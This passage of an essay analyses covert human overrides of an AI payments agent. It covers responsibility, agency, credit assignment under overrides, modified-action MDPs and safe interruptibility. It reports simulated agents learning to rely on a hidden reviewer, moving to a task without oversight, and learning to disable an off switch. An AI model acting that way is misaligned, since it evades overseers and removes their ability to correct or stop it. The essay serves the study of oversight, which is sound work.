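The second condition matters most here. When the reviewer does not intervene, the actual value of O is 0. If we hold O at 0 and change D to 0, neither the agent nor the reviewer stops the payment, and X becomes 0. So D = 1 is a cause of the safe outcome. Holding O at 0 formally sets aside a backup that was never used, much as Frankfurt sets aside Black.

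Now suppose the agent proposes "pay" and the reviewer overrides it, so D = 0, O = 1 and X = 1. Changing O to 0 while D stays at 0 makes X = 0, so the override is a cause even by the simple test. The agent's proposal is not a cause, because changing D to 1 leaves X at 1 whether we let O fall to 0 or hold it at its actual value of 1.

| Situation | D | O | X | Does X change if only D is reset and O follows its equation? | Cause of the safe outcome |
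|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stands by | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | The agent's proposal (D = 1) |
| Reviewer overrides | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | The override (O = 1) |

Unlike the Halpern-Pearl definition, the "but for" test cannot distinguish a careful agent from a careless one whose mistakes somebody catches, because it gives the same result for the agent in both rows.

In the second row, the agent's bad proposal caused the override, and the override caused the safe outcome, but it doesn't follow that the bad proposal caused the safe outcome. A well-known definition of causation, called NESS, implies that it did. NESS counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, and it lets causes link up in chains. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* calls a parallel result absurd, in which an assassin who does not shoot is a cause of the death because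 the victim then stays upright and a colleague's bullet hits him.

To fix this, the paper adds the condition that an event counts as a cause only if some alternative to it would not have produced the outcome along the same path or part of it. Here the bad proposal leads to safety by the path D, O, X. The alternative, a good proposal, also leads to safety, by the path D, X, which uses only variables from the first path. The bad proposal therefore doesn't count as a cause, and the paper's definition agrees with Halpern's on both rows of the table.

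If the reviewer can miss things, the model needs another variable for whether she is paying attention. Suppose the agent proposes "pay" while she is distracted, and the money goes out. The loss would not have happened if the agent had proposed "hold" or if she had been alert, so the proposal and her lapse both caused it. The agent made the same choice as in the case where she caught the mistake, but here it caused a loss.

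### Formal definitions of responsibility

Since causation depends partly on luck, formal definitions of responsibility also consider what the agent believed, or should have believed, when it acted. Halpern builds moral responsibility from causation, intention and a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. The degree depends on how much more likely the agent's action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have done:

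blameworthiness = [Pr(outcome | action) − Pr(outcome | alternative)] × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Negative differences and negative extra costs count as 0, and the final figure is the highest result among the alternatives. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less an alternative's extra cost excuses the agent.

The bad outcome here is that the money goes out. If holding costs no more than paying and there is no reviewer, the agent's blameworthiness for choosing "pay" is 1, because "pay" makes the outcome certain and "hold" rules it out. Blameworthiness falls to 0.1 if a reviewer misses one such payment in ten, and to 0 if she misses none. If holding costs 0.2 more than paying and N is 1, the three figures become 0.8, 0.08 and 0.

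Halpern finds the corresponding result reasonable for the version of Frankfurt's example in which Jones poisons Smith. Jones intends the death and his poisoning causes it, but his blameworthiness for it is 0 if the probabilities make it certain that Black would otherwise have got Jones to shoot Smith. Halpern compares Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway, though he adds that nobody could really be certain the army would succeed.

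When an override is covert, the formula's result depends heavily on whose probabilities are used. The company, which knows about the reviewer, would calculate 0.1, while the beliefs of the agent, which doesn't know about her, would give 1. Halpern does not always want to use the agent's beliefs, because a drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely. For a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, he would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. But if the reviewer is well hidden, the agent has no evidence of her, so even a careful agent would have put the figure near 1. The company's figure is useful for predicting losses, but using it to judge the agent's choice has the strange effect of making the same carelessness less blameworthy whenever the company hires a better reviewer.

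*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* defines responsibility using the agent's own probabilities. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome, in the amended sense described above, and if it believed that some alternative would have either made the outcome less likely, or left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. The second kind of alternative is included to handle cases like firing squads. If each of ten marksmen is certain that the others will shoot, none of them makes the death any more likely, so none would be responsible if only the likelihood of the death counted.

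This addition matters when an agent knows about its overseer. Suppose the agent carelessly holds a genuine invoice, certain that the reviewer would have held it anyway. Halpern's formula gives the agent a blameworthiness of 0 for the supplier's missing payment, because the agent could not have changed that outcome. The agent is responsible under the firing-squad clause, however, because it could have proposed "pay", and the reviewer would then have caused the missing payment.

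Neither paper discusses an AI whose proposals a human secretly replaces, but both definitions imply that the agent is not responsible for the hold, because its proposal did not cause it, or for a loss, because none occurred. The override does not change the agent's blameworthiness under Halpern's definition, which depends only on what was likely before the agent acted. In either model, the natural way to hold the agent responsible for the attempt is to treat the payment call itself as the outcome, because the agent caused that call and no later review can change that.

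### Whether an AI can be responsible at all

All of this assumes that an AI agent can be responsible. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that present machines cannot. On his account, responsible agents must control their actions, intend them, and know what harm will follow. Companies seem to meet these conditions through their policies and decision procedures, and he grants that a suitable machine could seem to meet them in the same way. But he thinks machines lack the required control, because their designers have put them in the position of people under covert manipulation.

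Courtenage supports this with two versions of a story. In one, X secretly limits Y to options that will make Z suffer, and would step in if Y tried anything else. Y can still be responsible, because harming Z may be Y's own wish. In the other, X manipulates Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y is not responsible, because Y acts on intentions that X put there. Courtenage thinks designing a machine has the same effect as this manipulation, since the design fixes what the machine seeks as well as what it can do.

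On this view, the payments agent's excuse comes from the company that trained it, not from the covert override, and would apply equally if nobody reviewed its work. A hidden reviewer resembles X in the first version because she limits what the agent can bring about without changing its choices.

Courtenage argues that a random element in a machine's choices does not make it free, because its designers decided to include that element and to make the machine follow it. The ability to rewrite its own code does not make it free either, because the original design governs the rewriting. He exempts companies from this argument because they consist of people whose wills no designer fixed. He allows that a machine with a sufficiently general design could be free enough to be responsible, but he does not say how general the design must be. A language model that businesses use for thousands of tasks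 its developer never listed is surely closer to that threshold than his own example, a program that classifies faces.

A defender of Fischer would question the comparison between design and manipulation. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom discusses a man called Plum. In one version, others manipulate Plum directly as he acts. In another, they shape him only at the beginning of his life. Fischer holds that Plum is not responsible in the first version, because the mechanism he acts from is not his own, but that he can be responsible in the second. Training that ends before an agent starts work looks more like early shaping than like direct manipulation, though the resemblance is weaker if the developer keeps adjusting the agent while it is in use. The resemblance also does not settle whether an AI can take responsibility for a mechanism in the way Fischer requires.

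Others deny that machines can be responsible because they lack consciousness. Courtenage disagrees, pointing out that we often do not hold young children or people with dementia responsible, although they are conscious, and that we hold companies responsible without their being conscious. The example of children shows only that consciousness is not enough for responsibility. The example of companies is more relevant, but his own argument weakens it. If human members make a company free enough to be responsible, they may also supply the consciousness that a machine lacks.

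List (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a narrower question in *Can AI systems have free will?* He defines a system as having free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, sometimes has alternatives to choose from, and has intentions that make the difference to what it does. A system meets these conditions if we cannot adequately explain its behaviour without treating it as this kind of agent. A chess computer does not qualify, because its rules explain its moves equally well. A more complex system might, even if it runs on deterministic code, because List locates alternatives at the level of beliefs and choices rather than circuits. But he considers free will necessary, not sufficient, for moral responsibility. A responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought, and he doubts that animals are, even if they have free will.

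List's third condition gives different results for proposed and executed actions. He says an intention makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. The payments agent's intention to pay can meet this test for the payment call but not for the movement of money, because a perfect reviewer keeps every suspicious invoice on hold whatever the agent intends. When the agent intends to hold an invoice and the reviewer does not intervene, the agent's intention does not make the difference to the invoice staying on hold either, because the reviewer would have held it anyway. An assessor who applied the test only to executed actions would therefore find that the agent lacked control of every suspicious invoice, including the ones it handled well.

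## Whether a secretly overridden system still counts as an agent

The payments agent may still count as an agent, and not only as a source of suggestions, even when a perfect reviewer makes its intentions irrelevant to what happens to suspicious invoices. The definition proposed in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) supports this view. It counts a system as an agent if its policy would change when its actions came to have different effects. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

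### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

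and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. The two figures swap if someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. They also swap if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that switches to "left" when it learns of either change is an agent on this definition.

The formal version has ordinary variables for what happens on one occasion, such as the mouse's choice and its final position. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the position is the probability of slipping, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. To look for an agent, an experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. She then cuts the choice off from its effects, for instance by making the final position random regardless of the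 choice. If the mouse was choosing to get the cheese, its decision rule should stop responding to where the cheese is.

The ice sometimes replaces the mouse's chosen move with the opposite one, as an erratic overseer might. Kenton and colleagues analyse human overrides in the same way, using Langlois and Everitt's model. The proposed action affects the world only through the executed action, a separate variable whose mechanism is the override rule. An agent that knew this rule would usually do worse by ignoring it, so its decision rule depends on the override rule.

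Langlois and Everitt drew an arrow from the override to the agent's policy, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before it chooses. The revised diagram omits this arrow. The agent sees only the state when it chooses, but its decision rule can still reflect how overrides work in general, so a system can be an agent even if it never observes an override.

Overrides change the incentives that the payments agent would have to adapt to. Using the earlier figures, with no reviewer, paying a suspicious invoice is worth −4.05 and holding it is worth −0.2, so "hold" is better by 3.85. If the reviewer changes nine in ten "pay" proposals to "hold", proposing "pay" is worth 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−4.05), or −0.585, and the advantage of "hold" shrinks to 0.385. If she changes every "pay" proposal, both proposals are worth −0.2, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

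If an experimenter studied only those invoices and left the perfect reviewer in place, the agent would have nothing to adapt to. She would have to change the override rule, for example by withdrawing the reviewer, and give the agent a chance to discover this. If the agent then moved towards "hold", it would pass the test. A perfect reviewer can therefore make the agent's choices ineffective without ending its agency, because the definition depends on what the system would do after such a change.

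### One override and many

Kenton and colleagues separate interventions by when they happen. A pre-policy intervention comes before the agent settles on its policy, so the agent can take it into account. A post-policy intervention comes afterwards, and the agent keeps its policy even if the intervention has made that policy a poor one.

A single covert override is a post-policy intervention, meaning that it occurs after the agent has chosen and leaves the policy that produced "pay" unchanged. The agent's failure to adapt is not evidence against its agency, because it had nothing to adapt to.

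This changes if someone puts the mouse back on the ice many times and it learns from earlier rounds, even if nobody tells it anything. Making the ice more slippery in every round is then a pre-policy intervention, because the mouse can learn about the change from where it ends up. Pushing the mouse once, after it has finished learning, is a post-policy intervention.

A payments agent could likewise learn about a standing practice of covert overrides from the results. Suppose it can see suppliers' balances, and one payment in fifty normally fails for technical reasons. If these failures are independent, the chance of five in a row is about three in a billion. After five failed payments to changed accounts, the agent would have good reason to think that such payments don't go through. It might blame the bank and never suspect a reviewer, but it would still have learned part of the override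 rule. Learning algorithms differ in whether they adapt to such a rule. To keep the practice hidden, the company would have to hide or falsify the results as well as say nothing about the reviewer.

### Training and deployment

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room is cold. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold rooms, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most reinforcement learning systems. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but a policy frozen after training generally does not.

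If the payments agent has a frozen policy, it may not be an agent in this sense, with or without a reviewer. The company's training process may still be one. If the company trains its next model on this year's invoice records, that process can adapt to overrides the current model never detects. The process could have an accurate record of every change the reviewer made, even if she is hidden from the model. If the company alters that record, the training process also receives false information.

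Language models complicate this, because they can change what they do without any change to their weights. If a model reads that payments to changed accounts keep failing, it may stop proposing them. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans are easy to test for agency because one can tell them that their actions now have different effects, and one can tell a language model the same thing. A company that wants to know how the model will respond to overrides during a long task should count what the model learns during the task as adaptation, though one could object that the model's policy is still the same fixed rule for turning everything it has read into an action. If this learning counts as adaptation, a deployed model can be an agent even though its weights are frozen.

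### Can an idle overseer change an agent's abilities?

Responsibility requires more than agency in this thin sense. Frankfurt's argument depends on the assumption that Jones keeps whatever abilities responsibility requires while Black stands by. The philosopher Neil Levy challenged this assumption in 2008 with examples in which an intervener who does nothing seems to give someone an ability.

Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* discusses a case that reverses Fischer's story of John and the sharks. Jillian swims well but has a phobia of deep water. She sees a child drowning and wrongly believes that she could overcome her fear. Unknown to her, a neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain and would calm her if she decided to attempt a rescue. She walks on, and the child drowns. Jillian seems responsible for the child's death, because she would have succeeded if she had tried. Although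 the neurosurgeon did nothing, without the neurosurgeon she would have panicked during a rescue, and she would be to blame only for not trying.

Levy infers that if an intervener who never steps in can still give someone an ability that matters to responsibility, we cannot assume that Black, the idle intervener in Frankfurt's example, takes none away. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* adds that there is no principled reason to count idle interveners who would help but ignore those who would hinder.

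Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna deny that Jillian gains such an ability. They hold that an intervener changes what someone is capable of only by actually intervening. Levy answers that a capacity can depend on currently inactive features of the surroundings. Randolph Clarke accepts that Jillian gains an ability but denies that a lesson about omissions, such as failing to save a child, carries over to actions, such as voting.

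Cova thinks Frankfurt's conclusion can survive even if Levy is right, because there are two ways to argue for it. Frankfurt's own argument, the indirect one, compares Jones with a Jones who has no Black in the background and claims that an idle Black makes no difference. Levy's examples cast doubt on that claim, but the direct argument doesn't use it. The direct argument starts from our judgment, when we read the story, that Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise, and concludes that the principle of alternate possibilities is false.

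Cova tested whether people make this judgement directly by giving 200 people a story about a security guard who decides to steal a car. If the guard had not decided to do so on his own, a device in his brain would have made him decide to at the same moment. Of the 179 people who agreed that he could not have avoided the theft, 163 (91%) held him responsible. Only 82 of the 179 said they had compared the story with one in which nobody was trying to control him. Among those who had not, 89% still held him responsible.

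This suggests that people don't need the indirect argument to reach its conclusion, but it doesn't show that their judgement is sound. Levy replied that such judgements may rest on a hidden assumption that a person's capacities lie entirely inside the head. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, answer that people could instead be relying on an ordinary distinction between general and specific abilities. The driver stranded without a car keeps the general ability to drive, but lacks the specific ability to drive then. Idle interveners easily change specific abilities, such as Jillian's ability to save this child, but are much less likely to change general ones, such as the ability to respond to reasons. Jillian already had that general ability, since her phobia of water would not have excused her if she had robbed someone further along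 the beach.

Cova and Naar's defence concedes that something outside a person can change her general abilities if it is always there, which matters for oversight. Suppose Mary can't swim, but her fairy godmother gives her a potion that would let her swim for an hour. If she never drinks it, we would hardly say that she had the general ability to swim during that hour. If she instead wears a necklace all her life that would make her a champion swimmer whenever she entered the water, we might well say that she can swim. Cova and Naar think this doesn't affect standard Frankfurt cases, because Black is present only once.

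A reviewer who checks every payment for as long as the company uses the agent is more like the necklace. If she catches every suspicious invoice, the agent may lack even the general ability to get one paid. But it keeps the general ability to choose "pay", which a permanent device like Black's could take away.

### Dispositions that fail when tested

Some philosophers believe that Jones could have chosen otherwise even with Black present. *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn, 2026) traces this view to Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, who link abilities to dispositions such as fragility. For Vihvelin, being able to do something is being disposed to do it as a result of trying. Fara similarly refers to a disposition to succeed when one tries. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and on this view people can likewise have abilities they never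 use, even if determinism is true. Clarke points out in *Free Will and Abilities to Act* that some theorists deny this last point.

An object can have a disposition that a test fails to reveal. Polystyrene packing around a fragile glass is a "mask", because the glass stays fragile but would not break if dropped. A sorcerer who would strengthen the glass the instant anyone struck it is a "fink", because the glass would stop being fragile during the test. Smith and Fara treat Black as a mask, but he looks more like a fink if he would rewire Jones's brain at the first sign of the wrong choice. Either way, they can say that Jones has the ability to choose otherwise as long as Black leaves him alone.

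This may not be the ability that responsibility requires. In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Cohen imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps in a dry part of the Grand Canyon. He still has the skill to swim 200 metres butterfly, but nobody could hold him responsible for not swimming it there. So if responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, it must require what Vihvelin calls a wide ability, which includes the means and opportunity as well as the skill.

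Cohen then argues that Black removes Jones's wide ability. In Cohen's example, Julie stands on a cliff opposite an injured camper. She knows that Black has put a device in her brain and will make a bridge appear if the device detects an involuntary sign that she is about to step forward. She walks away to get to a concert. She could have helped, because Black would have made the bridge appear if the sign had occurred. By the same reasoning, Jones could not have chosen otherwise, because Black would have intervened. Vihvelin might answer that Julie lacked the ability to help and only had a way of gaining it. But Julie seems responsible for not helping, so this answer would conflict with the principle of alternate possibilities, which Vihvelin wants to defend.

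Another defence of the principle is that "could have acted otherwise" has several senses, and that Jones could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters. Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, finds this promising at first but argues that it fails. Cohen's argument is more convincing than these defences, at least when the intervener would change the choice itself.

The payments reviewer would not change the agent's choice, so the agent keeps even the wide ability to choose "pay". She instead masks its disposition to get suspicious invoices paid. Turyn argues that a mask excuses someone only if it actually interferes and they are not responsible for its being there. A paramedic handcuffed to a streetlight by someone else is not to blame for failing to reach a patient, but Black, who never intervenes, gives Jones no such excuse. Masks also vary in strength, as thin and thick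 bubble wrap do. A reviewer who misses one "pay" in ten masks the agent's disposition less than one who misses none.

A covert override can also make the agent appear to have a disposition it lacks. Philosophers call this mimicking. Polystyrene isn't fragile, but it would seem fragile if a man who hated the sound of it hitting the floor destroyed every piece he heard fall. In the same way, when the reviewer changes "pay" to "hold", she makes a careless agent look cautious to anyone who sees only the executed actions.

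### Agent and overseer as one system

If the executed actions are cautious, perhaps the caution belongs to a larger agent made up of the software and the reviewer. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, gives a helpful example from the philosopher Alexander Bird. A fail-safe device monitors a pile of uranium and lowers boron rods into it if radiation reaches a critical point. The uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but the uranium and the lowered rods, taken together, are not. Both claims can be true because they describe different things.

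The payments agent and its reviewer differ in the same way:

| Ability | The agent | The agent and a perfect reviewer together |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing in the light of evidence of fraud | Only as far as its own policy allows | Yes, because the reviewer does so |
| Getting a suspicious invoice paid | Yes if nobody intervenes, but not under review | Only if the reviewer decides to let it through |
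| Keeping every suspicious invoice on hold | No, if its policy sometimes favours "pay" | Yes |

Whether the pair is also a single agent depends partly on how much detail a model includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with a blueprint for a thermometer. Their method identifies the blueprint as the decision if the model includes it, and the thermometer itself if not. Similarly, a company that recorded only executed actions and their results could find that "hold" was a decision without being able to tell whether the software or the reviewer had made it. That may be enough detail to predict whether suspicious invoices will be paid.

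But two decision-makers can still be separate agents even when it is useful to describe them as one. The same method assigns all the decisions to one agent when a human and a robot share a goal, and Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They suggest that a condition on what each agent can recall might distinguish the human from the robot. Under that condition, secrecy would probably be a reason to treat the payments agent and the reviewer as separate, because the payments agent doesn't know what the reviewer decided, whereas a single agent normally has access to its own earlier decisions.

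The software and its reviewer can together adapt to changes that the software alone cannot. If fraudsters switch from changing account numbers to forging letterheads, a reviewer who hears about it can start looking for forgeries, while a frozen model that hasn't been told will choose as before. The pair then meets the causal definition of an agent because of the reviewer. If the company removes her after a year in which every executed action was correct, it loses that ability to adapt, and the software again pays whatever its own policy favours.

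## How covert replacement distorts credit assignment

The actions the software's policy favours after the reviewer has gone depend partly on what it learned from the invoices she changed. Learning from them requires credit assignment, which means working out which earlier choice deserves credit or blame for an outcome. After a covert override, a learning program has to attribute the outcome to either the action it proposed or the one actually executed, and this can determine whether it becomes careful or careless.

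### Two records of the same invoices

The earlier figures left out the effort of checking, and that effort gives an agent a reason to be careless. Suppose that "pay" on a suspicious invoice earns the agent −10 if nobody intervenes, a safe outcome earns it 1, and checking the invoice itself subtracts 0.5. If the agent checks and then chooses "hold", it receives 0.5. If it chooses "pay" without checking and the reviewer changes the action to "hold", it receives 1, because the reviewer did the checking and her effort doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

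Suppose also that she catches 99% of these payments, missing the others at random, and that the record names the proposed action. The program then credits "pay" with the results of her work, and the average value of "pay" comes to

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

Careful holding is worth only 0.5, so the agent learns to propose "pay" and rely on a reviewer it doesn't know about. If she catches a share c of these payments, proposing "pay" is worth 11c − 10, which exceeds 0.5 when c is above 10.5/11, or about 95.5%.

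| Share of risky payments caught | Learned value of "pay" | Value of careful "hold" | What the agent learns to propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 0.5 | Hold |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0.5 | Hold |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.5 | Hold |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.5 | Pay |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | Pay |

A more reliable reviewer can therefore teach the agent a worse habit. The figure of 0.89 is correct for proposing "pay" while she is at work, but far too high for actually paying. If the company removes her, each careless proposal loses the company 10. Even while she stays, 0.89 is too high because it leaves out her effort. If each check that leads to an override also takes her effort worth 0.5, the company gets 0.89 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.40 per invoice, less than a careful agent would earn alone.

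Now suppose the record shows the executed action. Each payment she catches appears as "hold" with a value of 1, and only the ones she misses appear as "pay". The agent therefore learns that "pay" is worth −10. Its estimate for "hold" starts near 1, because she did the checking, and falls towards 0.5 as the agent starts to do its own checking. Both values are far above −10, so the agent becomes careful and stays careful if she leaves.

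However, the agent learns this only from a real loss. If she catches 99% of careless proposals, there is a 37% chance that she catches all of the first hundred. If she catches every one, "pay" never appears in the record and the agent's estimate of it never changes. An agent that initially expected "pay" to be worth 5 would keep proposing it indefinitely.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, describes the general problem. The usual proof that an agent will find the best policy assumes that it keeps trying every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks an action in some state breaks that assumption. Chen proposes a supervisor whose decision depends on how the agent reached the state. For example, if a robot might malfunction after two right turns in a row, the supervisor could block a right turn in a given square only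 when the robot had just turned right, so the robot could still try every action in every square. This would not help with an action that is harmful regardless of what the agent did before, such as paying a fraudster.

Naming the executed action can also fail when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. In the earlier version of the example, one suspicious invoice in twenty is fraudulent and paying it costs 100, while paying a genuine one earns 1. Suppose the reviewer phones each supplier, stops 99% of the fraudulent payments and lets all the genuine ones through. If the agent always proposes "pay", the payments that take effect have an average value of

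(0.95 × 1 − 0.0005 × 100) / 0.9505 ≈ 0.95

Without her, paying would be worth −4.05. Every entry lists the right action, but her phone calls determined which payments appear. The agent again learns to rely on her unless the record also includes what she found out.

### A decision process with overrides

Langlois and Everitt formalize the problem in general terms as a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a rule for how the state changes, and a discount factor γ (gamma) that reduces the weight of later rewards. The modified version adds the override rule, P_A. The reward and the next state depend on the current state *s* and the executed action *a*, not on the action the agent proposed.

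An agent's virtual policy is its own policy, and its empirical policy is the pattern of actions that take effect. Without overrides the two are the same, and the common objectives in reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. When actions are overridden, these objectives can lead to different policies.

Three of the four objectives rely on an action value, Q(s, a), of the form

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

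where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. They differ in how they value the next state.

| Objective | Algorithm | Action assumed to take effect in the next state | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The one with the highest value | Ignores them |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The one that takes effect after any override | Accounts for later overrides, not the current one |
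| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None: it compares whole policies by total reward | Accounts for all of them |

Q-learning ignores overrides because the override rule, P_A, does not appear in its equation. Its update credits the reward to the executed action and values the next state as if the best action there will take effect. The solution is therefore the same as it would be without an overseer. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning reaches this solution with probability 1 if every action takes effect in every state infinitely often. A reviewer who stops every payment violates this condition. The theorem also doesn't cover a reviewer who relies on private phone calls, because it requires the override rule to depend only on the policy and the state.

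Virtual Sarsa reaches the same solution under the same condition, provided its policy gradually settles on the actions with the highest estimated values. It samples a hypothetical next action from its own policy, so the reviewer has no influence on the choice. Researchers had seen Q-learning ignore overrides and ordinary Sarsa adapt to them, and had suggested that the difference depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa contradicts that hypothesis because it learns about the policy it is following but still ignores overrides.

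Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that took effect, so overrides affect how it values later states. Suppose the agent can send invoices to either of two queues, only one of which has a reviewer, and a badly designed reward favours fast payment over caution. The agent will rate "pay" above "hold". In the reviewed queue, the reviewer will often substitute "hold", so the agent will value that queue less and prefer the other. An override can never raise the value this algorithm gives a state, because the agent already proposes the action it rates highest. But once an invoice is in the reviewed queue, the agent still compares "pay" and "hold" as if its choice would take effect. Langlois and Everitt show that Empirical Sarsa's equations sometimes have no solution. When they have one, the algorithm converges to it, again provided that every action keeps taking effect in every state.

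Direct reward maximisation doesn't assign credit to individual actions. An evolution strategy, for example, tries variants of a policy and keeps changes that raise the total reward. The reviewer's actions affect that total, so the method finds the best policy for a world that includes her. In the payments example with a 99% catch rate, that policy would propose "pay" regardless of which action was recorded.

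For Q-learning, it matters which action the program records. Langlois and Everitt point out that if it records the action before the override, the override becomes part of how the environment responds. Q-learning then learns values that account for the override, which is why it valued "pay" at 0.89. This works only if the override depends solely on what the policy does in the current state. A supervisor who decides whether to override after watching a simulation of the agent in another situation doesn't meet that condition.

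Langlois and Everitt tested such a supervisor by running each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in every run. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit a flaw in the task, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose a less rewarding task that the supervisor did not oversee. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation, exploited the flaw in the real task and earned the most. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may still be the best choices, because their repeated attempts show the overseer that the reward is faulty.

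An algorithm that ignores human overrides also ignores damage to its own controls, unless the designer records the two differently. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment often replaced its chosen moves with random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it, but in a separate test they learned to disable their off switch. These tests used tiny simulated worlds, and the convergence proofs cover programs that store a separate value for every state and action, so neither the tests nor the proofs establish what a large neural network will learn.

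### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how a human could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers wanted it to carry boxes in.

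Their solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of a feature of the environment. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one an interruption imposes, the agent follows

θ × I × π_INT + (1 − θ × I) × π

Here I is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how strongly the history so far calls for an interruption, and θ (theta) limits the probability that the interruption goes ahead. According to Orseau and Armstrong, it then looks as if the agent "decides" by itself to act differently. In the payments example, the history would record "hold" as the agent's action, with nothing to show that the reviewer chose it.

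That resembles an altered record, but the method doesn't depend on deceiving the agent. The trigger I depends on the history, which the agent also has, so the agent may be able to see a stop signal arrive. Making the interruption look like the agent's own action isn't enough either, because safe interruptibility depends on how the algorithm updates its values. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not, although both receive the same kind of history.

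Their definition requires the agent to learn to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. It compares two ways of continuing from a history that includes interruptions. One follows the agent's policy without further interruptions, and the other follows the best possible policy for the uninterrupted task. In the strong version, the agent is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every imposed policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 makes the difference in value between the two continuations tend to zero. The weak version requires only that the average of this difference over time tends to zero.

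An agent can fail this test in a simple task with two rooms. In room 1, action *a* earns 1 and leads to room 2, while action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in room 1. In room 2, *a* earns 1, but a successful interruption forces *b*, which earns nothing there. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, always choosing *a* is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions in room 2 succeed at least half the time, its value falls to 1.75 or less, while staying in room 1 is worth 1.8. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will therefore stay in room 1, even though staying is worth 0.2 less than always choosing *a* in the uninterrupted task.

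Sarsa does count interruptions, because it learns the value of the policy it actually follows. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy. They also construct an idealised agent that is safely interruptible, in the weak sense, in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether methods that search directly over policies could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's result for reward maximisation suggests that the standard versions of these methods are not, since they adapt to every override.

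The guarantee also requires some interruptions to fail. If they always succeeded, the agent might never try some actions, and its value estimates might never become correct. One schedule in the paper sets θ for each state at 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ at 1, a reviewer who meant to intervene every time would leave about 200 of the first 10,000 suspicious invoices to the agent's policy. A smaller constant would leave fewer, but the agent would take longer to learn. Few companies would accept these failures with real payments, though they would be harmless in a simulation.

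### What developers record

Developers of reinforcement learning systems have dealt with the labelling problem for years, usually without meaning to hide anything from the agent. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that guarantee safety by restricting or changing an agent's actions, and identifies four conventions for what to store after a change. The table applies these conventions to the payments example, with a 99% catch rate and a penalty of 1 for each override.

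| Convention | Stored when the reviewer changes "pay" to "hold" | Learned value of "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | "Pay", with a reward of 1 | 0.89 |
| Adaption penalty | "Pay", with a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.10 |
| Safe action | "Hold", with a reward of 1 | −10 |
| Both | "Pay", with 0, and also "hold", with 1 | −0.10 |

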